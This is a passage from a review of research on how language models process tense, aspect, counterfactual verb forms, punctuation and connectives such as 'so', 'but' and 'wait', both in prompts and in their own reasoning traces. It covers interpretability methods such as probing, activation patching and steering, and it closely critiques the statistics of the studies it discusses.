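The models matched people on completed events but did far worse on events in progress. This study compares models with people directly, which ImperfectiveNLI does not, but its expected answers are more questionable. "Lena was running down the stairs" does not entail that she failed to reach the bottom. ImperfectiveNLI would label the outcome as unknown, so a strictly logical reader would choose "can't decide" and be marked wrong. This explains only a small part of the models' low scores, because they avoided a plain "true" or "false" in just 9% of their responses and mostly treated the event as finished.

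The models did respond to the verb form, however. The paper's statistical appendix gives average accuracies of 41% for events in progress and 46% for completed ones, which contradict the table but fit the share of "True" answers. If that is what they are, the models accepted "Lena downstairs" about 64% of the time after "was running" and 88% after "ran", so the progressive correctly made them accept it less often, but not by enough. Accuracy on events in progress stayed low even without the rest of the story, with some models improving and others getting worse.

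Another task asked for the cause of an event. In one story, Rob is on kitchen duty, Alisha starts arranging flowers in a special vase, and later there is a loud noise. If Rob "was washing" the dishes, he may still have been at the sink and dropped one. If he "washed" them, the noise more likely came from Alisha's vase. The models named events like Rob's dishwashing as the cause 35% of the time when the verb was progressive and 17% of the time when the event was complete. People named such events more often than the models did, and still did so in about a third of cases when the event was complete.

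Changing the aspect doubled the rate of one causal explanation in models that did badly when asked directly whether the event had ended. Aspect also affected continuations in the earlier pronoun experiments, which included no question about completion. There, "was handing" made GPT-2 more likely to continue with the giver. Larger models came closer to people on the causal question but not on the direct one. Llama 3.1 70B did well on the causal question and poorly on the direct one.

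### Verb forms that signal unreality

English past-tense forms do not always refer to the past. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2022) gives the example "If cats had liked vegetables, they would be cheaper to keep", in which the verb forms signal that cats do not like vegetables. A reader has to draw conclusions about the imagined situation without applying them to the real one.

*Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023), the fuller version of the study, tested five models that are now old, the largest of which was GPT-3. Each model chose between two endings for a sentence, such as "fish" and "cabbages" for "Families would feed cats with ...". The table shows how often each model preferred endings like "cabbages" in a large set of generated items. These endings are right in the first column and wrong in the others.

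| Model | If cats were vegetarians … would feed | Because cats are carnivores … would feed | If cats were vegetarians … In reality … feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 29.5% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 2.5% | 28.0% |
| BERT | 34.2% | 14.3% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 26.5% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 15.6% | 58.1% |

All five models preferred "cabbages" more often after the imagined premise than after the real one. But the word "vegetarians" could explain this, since it makes vegetables more likely regardless of the grammar. The last column tests for that by returning to reality after the same premise. Only GPT-3 changed its preference substantially, and on a small set of hand-written items its figure fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%. The return to reality also adds the words "In reality" as well as changing "would feed" to "feed", so the column does not isolate the effect of the verb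 form.

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of verb form in a follow-up test on GPT-3. The model was given "If the pet had loved vegetables, it would be very surprising. In fact ...", which could end in "fish" or "cabbages". "Fish" is the better ending because the first sentence implies that the pet does not love vegetables. Changing "feed" to "would feed" moves the feeding into the imagined situation and makes "cabbages" the better ending. With this change, GPT-3's preference for "fish" dropped from 34.8% to 14.0%, the largest effect of the three small edits they tried. Deleting "In fact" left the preference almost unchanged at 35.5%.

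Changing "feed" to "would feed" shifted GPT-3's answers in the right direction, but with "feed" it chose the correct ending in barely a third of cases, fewer than the 42.5% when it saw the second sentence alone. The word "vegetables" evidently made it more likely to choose "cabbages" throughout, and "would" made that choice more likely still. A model that always chose "cabbages" would score perfectly on the "would feed" version, so GPT-3's score of 86% there is poor evidence that it had understood the premise.

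Later studies do not show how much of this has changed. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) found that models did poorly on hypothetical statements, including unreal conditionals. But unreal conditionals differ from plain statements in more than tense, so low scores on them cannot be attributed to verb form.

Controlled tests of plain tense changes in reasoning problems are scarce. The comparison of "feed" with "would feed" is clean, but it covers only one model, from 2022, and the change adds a modal verb. Li and colleagues also generated items with "had been" in place of "were", but they reported the results for both forms together. No comparable test exists for ordinary word problems, where the tense of one verb can decide the answer. In an invented example, "Tom had 5 marbles. Yesterday he gave 2 away" leaves him with 3, while "Tom has 5 marbles. Yesterday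 he gave 2 away" leaves him with 5.

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question on newer models. It gave "if" sentences in four languages to 313 people and 25 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one item, Mary said that Paul will get 50 euros if he mows the lawn, nobody has mowed it, and the question is whether Paul got the money. People tend to say no. Some models kept to the strict logic of "if", under which Paul might have earned the money another way. All the sentences use ordinary verb forms such as "mows" and "will get". Repeating the test with "had mowed" and "would have got" would show whether the verb form alone leads those models to the human answer.

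## How markers are represented inside the network

Researchers can read and change every number an open model computes between the prompt and the answer. Doing so can show where in the network a full stop, a connective or a verb ending affects the answer.

### Layers, hidden states and attention

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. GPT-2 small has 12 and Llama 3 8B has 32. Every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that each layer updates. Information moves between tokens through attention, which adds to each token's state a weighted sum of information from the tokens so far:

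information added at token i = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ₁ + aᵢ₂ + … + aᵢᵢ = 1

Here vⱼ is the information available from token j, and aᵢⱼ is its weight for token i. A layer contains several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

In models that predict text from left to right, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A full stop comes after all the words in its sentence, so its hidden state can hold a summary of the whole sentence. Later tokens can use that summary instead of going back to each word. A full stop also has little meaning of its own, which may leave more room for the summary. The design doesn't require a model to work this way, so whether it does depends on its training.

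### Attention sinks

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *SepLLM*, found that commas and full stops received more attention than nouns and verbs when Llama 3 8B processed a mathematics problem. They then restricted the model's attention to the first few tokens, the punctuation marks and the most recent tokens. The model did about as well on GSM8K as before while storing less than half as much information. This fits the idea that punctuation marks hold summaries of the preceding text, although the most recent tokens may have included much of a short problem.

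High attention alone does not show that a token holds a summary, because some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share of attention despite carrying little information. A common explanation, described by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. It usually goes to the first token, which every later token can attend to, but sinks also form at full stops and line breaks.

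Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention. In a version with a gate that lets an attention head contribute nothing, the share fell to 4.8%. Kimi K3, a large model from 2026, has such gates, so it may not show the attention patterns found in older models.

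### Rebuilding the text from one token

Attention weights show which tokens a model draws on, but not what information they hold. Razzhigaev and colleagues measured this for individual tokens. They took one token's hidden states from every layer, combined them into a single list of numbers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from that list. The token's score is the surprisal of the true text:

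C = −log P(preceding text | the token's hidden states)

A low score means that the token holds a lot of information about what came before. In Wikipedia passages, punctuation marks, prepositions and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores, and nouns had some of the highest. The pattern held across the OPT, Phi and Llama model families.

Full stops are therefore not unique in holding a lot of context, since "the" does too, even though it doesn't mark the end of anything. This may be because the model needs a lot of context to predict the word after "the". A noun's hidden state has to represent the noun itself as well as context.

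The score measures how much a trained copy can recover rather than how much the original model uses. Deleting all punctuation barely lowered MMLU scores, so other tokens can evidently hold most of the information needed to answer those questions.

### Zeroing the punctuation

A more direct test is to erase the information a model stores at a token and check whether its answer changes. *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) applies this test to GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The models solved small logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", answering true, false or unknown. They scored only 27 to 45% at first, so the researchers trained them on the task until they reached 93 to 96%.

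The researchers then set hidden states to zero, one layer at a time. They call punctuation sufficient in a layer if accuracy stays high when they zero every token except the full stops and the question mark. They call it necessary if accuracy falls sharply when they zero only those marks. The table counts layers from 0.

| Model | Layers where punctuation was sufficient | Layers where it was both sufficient and necessary |
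|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 to 11 | five of 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | first and last | first |
| Gemma 2B | 12, 15 and 17 | none |

In GPT-2, the question mark alone was sufficient in the last five layers. Its position helps explain this. It comes at the end of the prompt, where a left-to-right model computes its answer, so the information would have to collect there even if the prompt ended with a word. Full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4.

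An experiment that swapped hidden states between texts gives better evidence that full stops hold summaries. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state of the full stop after "Dave is nice" with that of the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked the model, "Is Ben purple?" If the full stop holds a summary, the model should answer as if it had read "Ben is purple". DeepSeek did so in about 60% of cases when the swap was in layer 4, but only about 20% in other layers. The effect in GPT-2 also peaked in layer 4. Swapping the words of the sentence but not the full stop worked in the first layers, then lost much of its effect around layer 4. The information therefore seems to move from the words to the full stop around there. This fits an earlier finding in Chauhan and Geiger's *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* (2024). In Gemma, swapping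 the full stop had almost no effect.

A marker can be necessary even when the information it carries also exists elsewhere. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the question mark alone was enough for a correct answer, yet zeroing only the full stops ruined accuracy. Accuracy also fell as the researchers restored more of the other words. They suggest that the extra words dilute the question mark's information. Alternatively, a text with all its full stops set to zero may be so unlike anything in training that the network stops working normally.

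No single account of punctuation fits all three models. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with a shorter maximum text length compress more, and they rank GPT-2's limit as the shortest, followed by DeepSeek's and then Gemma's. But their table lists a longer limit for DeepSeek (16,000 tokens) than for Gemma (8,000). The models also differ in size, design and training, so the cause of their different handling of punctuation is unknown. A finding about full stops in GPT-2 may not hold for another model, especially a much larger one.

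### From "so" and "yet" to an answer

The information in a short connective must also reach the place where the model computes its answer. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, traced this process in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The models filled the gap in sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" with "able" or "unable". Replacing "so" with "yet" changes the relation to concession, which Bhattacharyya and Wein call antithesis, and reverses the answer.

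A model could learn to answer "able" after "so" and "unable" after "yet" without using the rest of the sentence. Sentences with negative verbs prevent this because they reverse the answers, and adding "not" reverses them again.

| First clause | Answer after "so" | Answer after "yet" |
|---|---|---|
| John studied hard | able | unable |
| She breaks rules | unable | able |
| She did not break rules | able | unable |

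ChatGPT wrote 130 items for training classifiers, and the researchers checked another 30 by hand for testing. Without solved examples in the prompt, Llama reached an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80. (F1 combines two kinds of accuracy, and 1 is perfect.) The connective and the verb in the first clause had the most influence. "So" pushed the answer towards "able" after a positive verb and towards "unable" after a negative one, while "yet" did the opposite.

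Llama's success contrasts with the chance-level results on concession in Brubaker and colleagues' test, which included the closely related Llama 3.1. But a model can fill the gap by combining the connective with a familiar expectation, such as that studying helps people pass exams, whereas the wug sentences require it to work backwards from the connective to a fact about something unfamiliar.

To find where the answer formed, Bhattacharyya and Wein used activation patching. They ran the model on two versions of a sentence, such as one with "so" and one with "yet", copied part of the network's internal state from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer moved. If D is the difference between the model's scores for "able" and "unable", the effect is:

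effect = (D after patching − D original) / (D other version − D original)

An effect of 0 means the copied state did not change the answer, and an effect of 1 means it moved the answer all the way to the other version's.

Patching at the connective changed Llama's answer only in the early to middle layers. At the last token of the prompt, patching the full hidden state had little effect in the lower layers but flipped the answer around layer 15 of 32. The information from "so" or "yet" had therefore reached the end of the prompt by the middle of the network. Changing the attention output in later layers had little lasting effect, so those layers seem mostly to carry forward an answer already determined.

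Some layers also pushed towards one answer regardless of the sentence. Attention tended to favour "unable" in layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12, and "able" in layers 6, 7, 15 and 22. A model can therefore have a bias that the connective must outweigh.

The route also depended on the prompt. Bhattacharyya and Wein listed the 1,000 most influential connections between parts of the network, once with solved examples in the prompt and once without. Only 51% of the connections appeared in both lists, and only 33.9% did for negative verbs. This may help explain why the layout of solved examples affects answers, although they did not vary delimiters. They also patched only sentences that the model had answered correctly, so their results show only how it reaches correct answers.

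### Directions for tense and aspect

Simple classifiers can accurately identify a verb's tense and aspect from a model's hidden states. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, trained such classifiers, called probes, on hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used sentences with a single combination of tense and aspect, such as "She has driven her car". The best probes reached F1 scores of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect in both models.

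Probe scores were above 0.9 even before the first layer, where the network has not yet combined any words. A probe can succeed at that point by detecting forms such as "was" or "-ing", so a high score does not show that the model has computed whether an event ended.

The researchers also looked for directions, patterns of numbers that they could add to a hidden state to make it more "past" or more "progressive". The overall directions for tense and aspect were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. Changing one therefore hardly affects the other, much as English can combine any tense with any aspect. This evidence is more direct than Ma and Miyao's comparison of verb forms in BERT, because it comes from two of the models that Ma and Miyao tested.

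To check whether the directions affect behaviour, Klerings and colleagues added them while the model was writing:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × direction

The number α sets the strength. The table shows how often models that could write any sentence produced one that had the intended form and was still usable.

| Model | Tense | Aspect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 51% |

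When the prompt asked the models to repeat a sentence or change its tense or aspect, success fell to between 18% and 73%. All these figures are for the best layer and strength the researchers found, and were judged with their own probes, so another test might give lower rates.

Steering often changed more than the verb. Steering Llama towards the present tense turned a sentence about a sunset into one about a 25-year-old vegetarian. When Llama was supposed to repeat "He has thought about this", steering it towards the past tense produced "He had not thought about anything else", which also adds a negation. The effect also depended on timing. Steering just before the verb changed "It is snowing" to "It was snowing", but steering at the verb did nothing, and steering continuously produced "It was a day".

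These results show that the directions can affect which verb form a model writes. Klerings and colleagues did not ask the models whether the events described had been completed, so the experiment does not show that the models use these directions to answer such questions.

### Information that does not reach the answer

A probe can find information that the model does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. Erasing the information is a better test of its importance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites an earlier experiment of this kind, in which a probe's accuracy for a property did not reliably predict how much erasing that property changed the model's behaviour.

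Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found that a probe recovered the correct answer far more often than the models gave it. They tested models on 80 questions whose prompts contradicted common sense, such as one describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The probe recovered the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time in every model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 53% of the time.

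Such a high score from the smallest model suggests that the probe may have detected something simple in the wording, although Ding and Zhang argue that their controls rule this out. They also tried to correct one model's answers by changing its hidden states. Shifting the states along a single direction had no detectable effect. They corrected 57% of the errors by replacing the whole state in a late layer with one from a similar question that agreed with common sense, but this may have carried over that question's answer.

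*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap on a task where models had to pick the right value from competing ones. When a model chose the wrong value, a probe could still recover the right one from the last layer 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

Probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B distinguish "was building" from "built" almost perfectly, yet in Ma and Miyao's test the model nearly always took "was building" to entail "built". The model may have failed to use the verb form, but the right answer also depends on telicity (whether the event has a natural endpoint), which the probes did not test. Changing the direction that encodes aspect while the model answers the question would show whether it uses that information at all.

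The missing experiment for connectives is to patch activations between the "because" and "although" sentences about wugs. This would show whether the model loses the difference between the two words before the end of the prompt, or keeps it but fails to use it when answering "yes" or "no".

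## Connectives in a model's own written reasoning

In most experiments on connectives so far, the prompt supplied the connective. In a reasoning trace, the model writes its own, and each word it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. A model that has just found x = 4 will probably use that value if it continues with "So" and look for an error if it continues with "But".

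One such word can also make others more likely. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted "wait" once into each of 100 traces in which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had never written it. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" was about 100 times higher than before.

### Entropy and forks

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could come next:

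H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

The entropy is 0.69 nats if "So" and "But" each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 nats if "So" has a probability of 0.99 and "But" has 0.01.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) calculated the entropy of the next-token prediction at more than a million positions in the reasoning model Qwen3-8B's answers to problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. At about half of the positions, the entropy was below 0.01, so the next token was almost certain. At a fifth of them, it was above 0.672, which is close to the entropy of an even choice between two words. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the uncertain positions forks.

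Connectives tend to fall at points where the reasoning could go several ways, because they often open a new step. When a step has just ended, the model could build on the result, check it or try something else, and all three would be grammatical. In the middle of a word or an equation, there is usually only one sensible continuation.

In *Where Reasoning Breaks*, Park and Lei (2026) counted connectives in the reasoning traces of two small open models solving ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. Their list covers ten kinds of relation but leaves out "and" and "or".

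| | Gemma 3 4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives as a share of all tokens | 4.05% | 6.73% |
| Connectives as a share of the most uncertain 10% of tokens | 18.42% | 18.58% |
| Share of connectives with entropy above 1 | 40.9% | 56.8% |
| Share of other tokens with entropy above 1 | 7.1% | 23.0% |

Connectives are clearly over-represented among the uncertain tokens, but more than 80% of those tokens are not connectives. A word like "wait" is also not always an uncertain token. Ding and colleagues found that in the traces where "wait" was most frequent, it had an average probability of 0.88 where the model wrote it.

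High entropy also doesn't prove that a choice matters. Entropy can be as high when a model chooses between the near-synonyms "so" and "therefore" as when it chooses between "so" and "but". Wang, Yu and colleagues therefore tested the forks directly by varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. They found that lowering it at the forks hurt accuracy more than lowering it elsewhere.

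They then trained models with rewards for correct answers, but updated them only on the most uncertain 20% of tokens. Compared with training on every token, this raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 on AIME 2025. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods worked about equally well. Training on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. Forks as a group evidently matter for learning to reason, but the experiment did not test connectives separately from other uncertain words.

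### Adding "Wait" and taking it away

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the practice of inserting a word to prolong a model's reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 reasoning traces. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, they could block the stop signal and append "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added "Wait" and found three.

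On AIME 2024, the method raised accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more problems out of 30. Then the gains levelled off, and blocking the stop signal too often could send the model into loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results, because the model may switch back and forth between solutions.

Muennighoff and colleagues also compared "Wait" with other words, forcing the model to continue twice each time. The model solved one more AIME problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word. On 198 difficult science questions, it scored 59.6% with each of the three words and 55.1% when forced to continue without one. Adding a word seems to have helped, but the choice of word made little difference.

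Removing words such as "but" and "wait" from a model's reasoning can raise or lower its accuracy. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) banned 17 such words, including "however" and "check", in three reasoning models with at most 32 billion parameters. On three sets of competition mathematics, the models' written reasoning became 13 to 31% shorter, and accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +6.0 points. Smaller models trained to imitate a larger model's output did worse without the words, losing more than 12 points on AIME 2025.

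Some of the gains probably come from shorter traces being more likely to finish within the token limit. Wang, Feng and colleagues counted a trace as wrong if it was still unfinished after 32,768 tokens. When Ding and colleagues suppressed similar words, the share of failures they blamed on excessive checking or cut-off answers fell from 86% to 37%.

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked a list of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". As a control, which the other studies lack, they blocked random words or words that the model used just as often in separate runs. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), an exam and two mathematics tests, averaged over five runs.

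| Blocked words | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| "wait", "hmm" and similar | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |
| random words | 61.5% | 39.0% | 20.1% | 88.8% |
| equally frequent words | 64.9% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 88.4% |

Blocking "wait" and similar words gave better results than blocking other words on all four tests, so the gains were not just a side effect of banning words. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 5.0 points on AIME 2024 and 3.0 on GSM8K. The study's token limit was only 4,096, which again favours shorter traces.

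The models also kept checking their work without the banned words. One wrote that there must be a mistake in its understanding, reread the problem and corrected the answer. A model that can't write "wait" may therefore begin a check with other words.

*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured the average probability of various words at the start of a paragraph. In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, "Wait" averaged 25.8% in wrong traces and 15.4% in correct ones, while "Therefore" averaged 1.6% in wrong traces and 4.1% in correct ones. This doesn't show that "wait" causes errors, because hard problems can produce both more checking and more errors. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that words like "wait" become more frequent as problems get harder.

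Words associated with wrong answers do not necessarily cause the errors. When Hwang and colleagues suppressed these words, the same model's average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. Suppressing the words associated with correct answers lowered it only to 80.2%. In a model trained on just 1,000 traces, suppressing either group raised accuracy. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this model had copied the words without learning when to use them.

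Different words may also have different effects. In *PathCal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) made certain words less likely in the reasoning traces of a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose when they targeted only "but", stayed about the same when they targeted only "wait", and dropped sharply when they targeted all the reflection words together. Each result comes from a single run on a small test, so the order of the individual words is uncertain.

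### One random swap

Banning a word changes the whole trace. Park and Lei instead replaced a single connective in a trace with a random one from their list and let the model continue from there. The table shows how this affected the final answers on ZebraLogic. The starting accuracy, 39.7%, is close to that of the two 4-billion-parameter models in the study.

| Original answer | Answer after the swap | Share of all puzzles |
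|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 23.4% |
| correct | wrong | 16.3% |
| wrong | wrong | 50.5% |
| wrong | correct | 9.8% |

Of the chains that had been correct, the swap derailed

16.3 / (23.4 + 16.3) = 16.3 / 39.7 = 41.1%

and of those that had been wrong, it repaired

9.8 / (50.5 + 9.8) = 9.8 / 60.3 ≈ 16.2%.

Accuracy fell by 6.5 points, much less than one would expect from the first figure. It was 23.4 + 16.3 = 39.7% before the swap and 23.4 + 9.8 = 33.2% afterwards. Wrong chains outnumbered correct ones by three to two, so even a low repair rate offset more than half of the new errors. The flip rate was 16.3 + 9.8 = 26.1%, four times the loss in accuracy.

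Park and Lei conclude from the gap between 41.1% and 16.2% that far more connectives can make a correct chain go wrong than can correct a wrong one. But any disturbance would produce a gap of this kind, because a correct answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer can change to another wrong one. Some of the corrections may also be luck, because the puzzles are multiple-choice.

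### Whether the meaning does the work

The swap shows that changing a connective can change the answer, but it does not show why. The model may be following the different logical relation that the new word expresses, or any unexpected word at that point may disrupt its reasoning.

Park and Lei tested this on deduction problems from BIG-Bench Hard. In some chains, they replaced a connective with another from the same class, such as "but" with "however". As a further control, they replaced an uncertain non-connective word with a random token.

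| Replacement | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| connective → random connective | 22.8% |
| connective → connective of the same class | 21.7% |
| other uncertain word → random token | 13.0% |

Swaps within a class did only 1.1 points less damage than random ones, a difference small enough to be chance on a test of about 1,000 questions. The gap should be much larger if the damage came mainly from changing the logical relation. The position mattered more, since changing a connective derailed nearly twice as many chains as changing another uncertain word. A connective often comes at the start of a step, where little of the following text is fixed. When a strange word appears in the middle of a sentence, the model has more context to help it recover.

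The classes are too broad to rule out an effect of meaning, though. The causal class contains both "therefore" and "because", which put cause and effect in opposite orders, and the temporal class contains both "before" and "after", so a swap within a class can reverse what the sentence says. It can also make the sentence ungrammatical, as when "contrary to" replaces "but". A sharper test would compare the effect of replacing "so" with "therefore" and with "but" at the same positions, using replacements to which the model assigns about equal probability.

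Park and Lei's evidence for the role of meaning comes from the repairs, where a change made a wrong chain correct. They calculated how often each kind of change did this with Gemma 3 4B. These are the highest rates.

| Original connective | Replacement | Wrong chains repaired |
|---|---|---|
| causal ("therefore") | example ("for example") | 38.6% |
| causal | analogy ("similarly") | 32.9% |
| causal | condition ("unless") | 27.2% |
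| causal | contrast ("but") | 26.9% |

According to the paper, the model had drawn a conclusion too early, and the new relation sent its reasoning in another direction. This is plausible, and the rates are well above the 16.2% for random swaps on ZebraLogic, although that was a different test. But the table gives the best results from many possible pairs of classes and omits the number of chains behind each. It also omits the repair rate for swaps within the causal class, which would be the most useful comparison. If replacing "therefore" with "thus" repaired nearly as many chains, the change of relation could not explain the repairs.

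Park and Lei add that 61.0% of the repairs across classes began with a causal connective. That figure means little unless we know what share of all the replaced connectives were causal. The replacements may also have worked simply by delaying the conclusion, since a model that has to write an example first gets another chance to correct its mistake.

The experiments therefore give good evidence that a reasoning chain is sensitive to changes at its connectives, but only weak evidence that the relation a connective states causes this sensitivity.

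### "So" or "But" after the same beginning

Jiang and colleagues made the comparison cleaner by fixing both the text before the connective and the two words they compared. They cut the 7-billion-parameter model's traces off partway, forced the next word to be "So" or "But", and let the model finish. The value of a word *m* after a beginning *s* is the chance of reaching the correct answer:

V(s, m) = P(correct final answer | s followed by m)

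They also let the model continue freely from each beginning and grouped the beginnings by how often these continuations succeeded. "Low" means at most 25% of the time, "high" means at least 75%, and "middle" means anything in between.

| Test | Chance of success | After "So" | After "But" | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | low | 7.1% | 10.0% | −3.0 |
| MATH500 | middle | 57.5% | 50.3% | +7.1 |
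| MATH500 | high | 97.6% | 97.7% | −0.1 |
| AIME 2024 | low | 4.8% | 10.5% | −5.6 |
| AIME 2024 | middle | 58.8% | 52.5% | +6.2 |
| AIME 2024 | high | 89.7% | 89.1% | +0.6 |
| AIME 2025 | low | 8.2% | 7.1% | +1.1 |
| AIME 2025 | middle | 36.8% | 47.1% | −10.3 |
| AIME 2025 | high | 95.4% | 96.3% | −0.9 |

The choice made the largest difference in the middle group on all three tests. When the model was already on course for the correct answer, "But" did not noticeably lower the success rate, although the rate was high enough to fall a great deal. This fits the finding that models can check a correct result and keep it.

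Which word worked better varied by test. In the middle group, "So" was better on MATH500 and AIME 2024, while "But" was better on AIME 2025. Some variation is to be expected, because "So" should help when the reasoning up to that point is sound, and "But" should help when it contains an error. The average effect therefore depends on the share of beginnings that are sound. Difficulty alone probably does not explain the variation, because the model found both AIME tests hard, yet "So" was better on one and "But" on the other.

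Chance is another candidate. Jiang and colleagues ran only four continuations for each forced word, so each measured value had to be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the true chance is one half, the difference between the two words at a single beginning has a standard error of

√(0.25/4 + 0.25/4) ≈ 0.35,

or 35 points. Averaging over *n* beginnings divides this by √n. There were at most three beginnings per problem, and each AIME test has 30 problems, so at most 90 beginnings had to fill all three groups. (The paper lists 60 problems for AIME 2025, but every score it reports for that test is a whole number of thirtieths.)

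The paper does not give the size of each group. If the middle group had 30 beginnings, the standard error would be about 6.5 points. The +6.2 would then be within one standard error of zero and the −10.3 about 1.6 standard errors away, so neither would be clearly different from zero. The reversal on AIME 2025 may therefore be partly or wholly noise. MATH500 has 500 problems and could supply many more beginnings. If its middle group had 150, the standard error would be about 3 points, and the +7.1 would probably be real.

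### Methods that act on connectives

Park and Lei built three methods on the idea that better connectives lead to better reasoning.

Steering adds a fixed direction to the model's hidden state, as in the experiments on tense and aspect. This direction is the average, over many examples, of the change to the hidden state that would most increase the probability of the reference connective.

Local branching applies when the model's top candidate is a connective and at least one other connective is in its top 20. The model writes 20 tokens after each candidate, and a formula selects the continuation with the best combination of low entropy and high probability. This favors high-confidence continuations, which may still be wrong.

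Park and Lei used preference training to change how a model chooses connectives. When the model reached a connective in its reasoning about a training puzzle, they tried its own choice and five random ones, and had the model continue from each to a final answer. If one connective led to a correct answer and another to a wrong one, they trained the model to prefer the first at that point, without training it on the rest of the text.

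The table gives the average accuracy over five logic tests. Self-consistency is a common alternative that has the model answer five times and takes the most frequent answer. The last column shows running time relative to ordinary decoding for the two 4-billion-parameter models, with Gemma listed first.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma 3 12B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
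| ordinary decoding | 63.9% | 61.5% | 71.4% | 63.6% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| steering | 64.4% | 62.3% | 71.7% | 67.0% | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| local branching | 65.4% | 62.5% | 70.8% | 67.1% | 1.45 / 1.53 |
| preference training | 64.7% | 62.5% | 71.6% | 66.4% | 1.12 / 0.93 |
| self-consistency | 65.2% | 63.8% | – | – | 2.80 / 4.09 |

On the two small models, the gains are 0.5 to 1.5 points. Park and Lei report slightly higher averages, 65.7% and 63.3%, but they pick the best of the three methods for each test after seeing the results. Self-consistency beats each method used alone on Phi-4-mini but takes much more compute. The times for preference training don't include the training itself.

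The larger gains for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the only reasoning model in the group, come entirely from one test. Its score on the BIG-Bench Hard problems rose from 70.2% to between 86.4% and 92.5% with the three methods. But it also rose to 91.3% with beam search, a general method that keeps several candidate texts at once and does not treat connectives differently from other words. The original score may therefore have been low for a reason unrelated to connectives. On the other four tests, all three methods slightly lowered the model's average score.

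Choosing connectives carefully helps much less than one might expect given that a random swap can derail 41.1% of correct chains, because a model's usual choice is already far better than a random one. The damage from bad connectives is therefore a poor guide to how much better ones could help.

Jiang and colleagues' method, PathCal, adjusts the probabilities of a few words while the model is writing. Let C be the total probability of words such as "So" and "Therefore", and B a weighted total for words such as "But", "However" and "Alternatively". The method acts most strongly when the two are in close competition, as measured by

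gate = 4CB / (C + B)²

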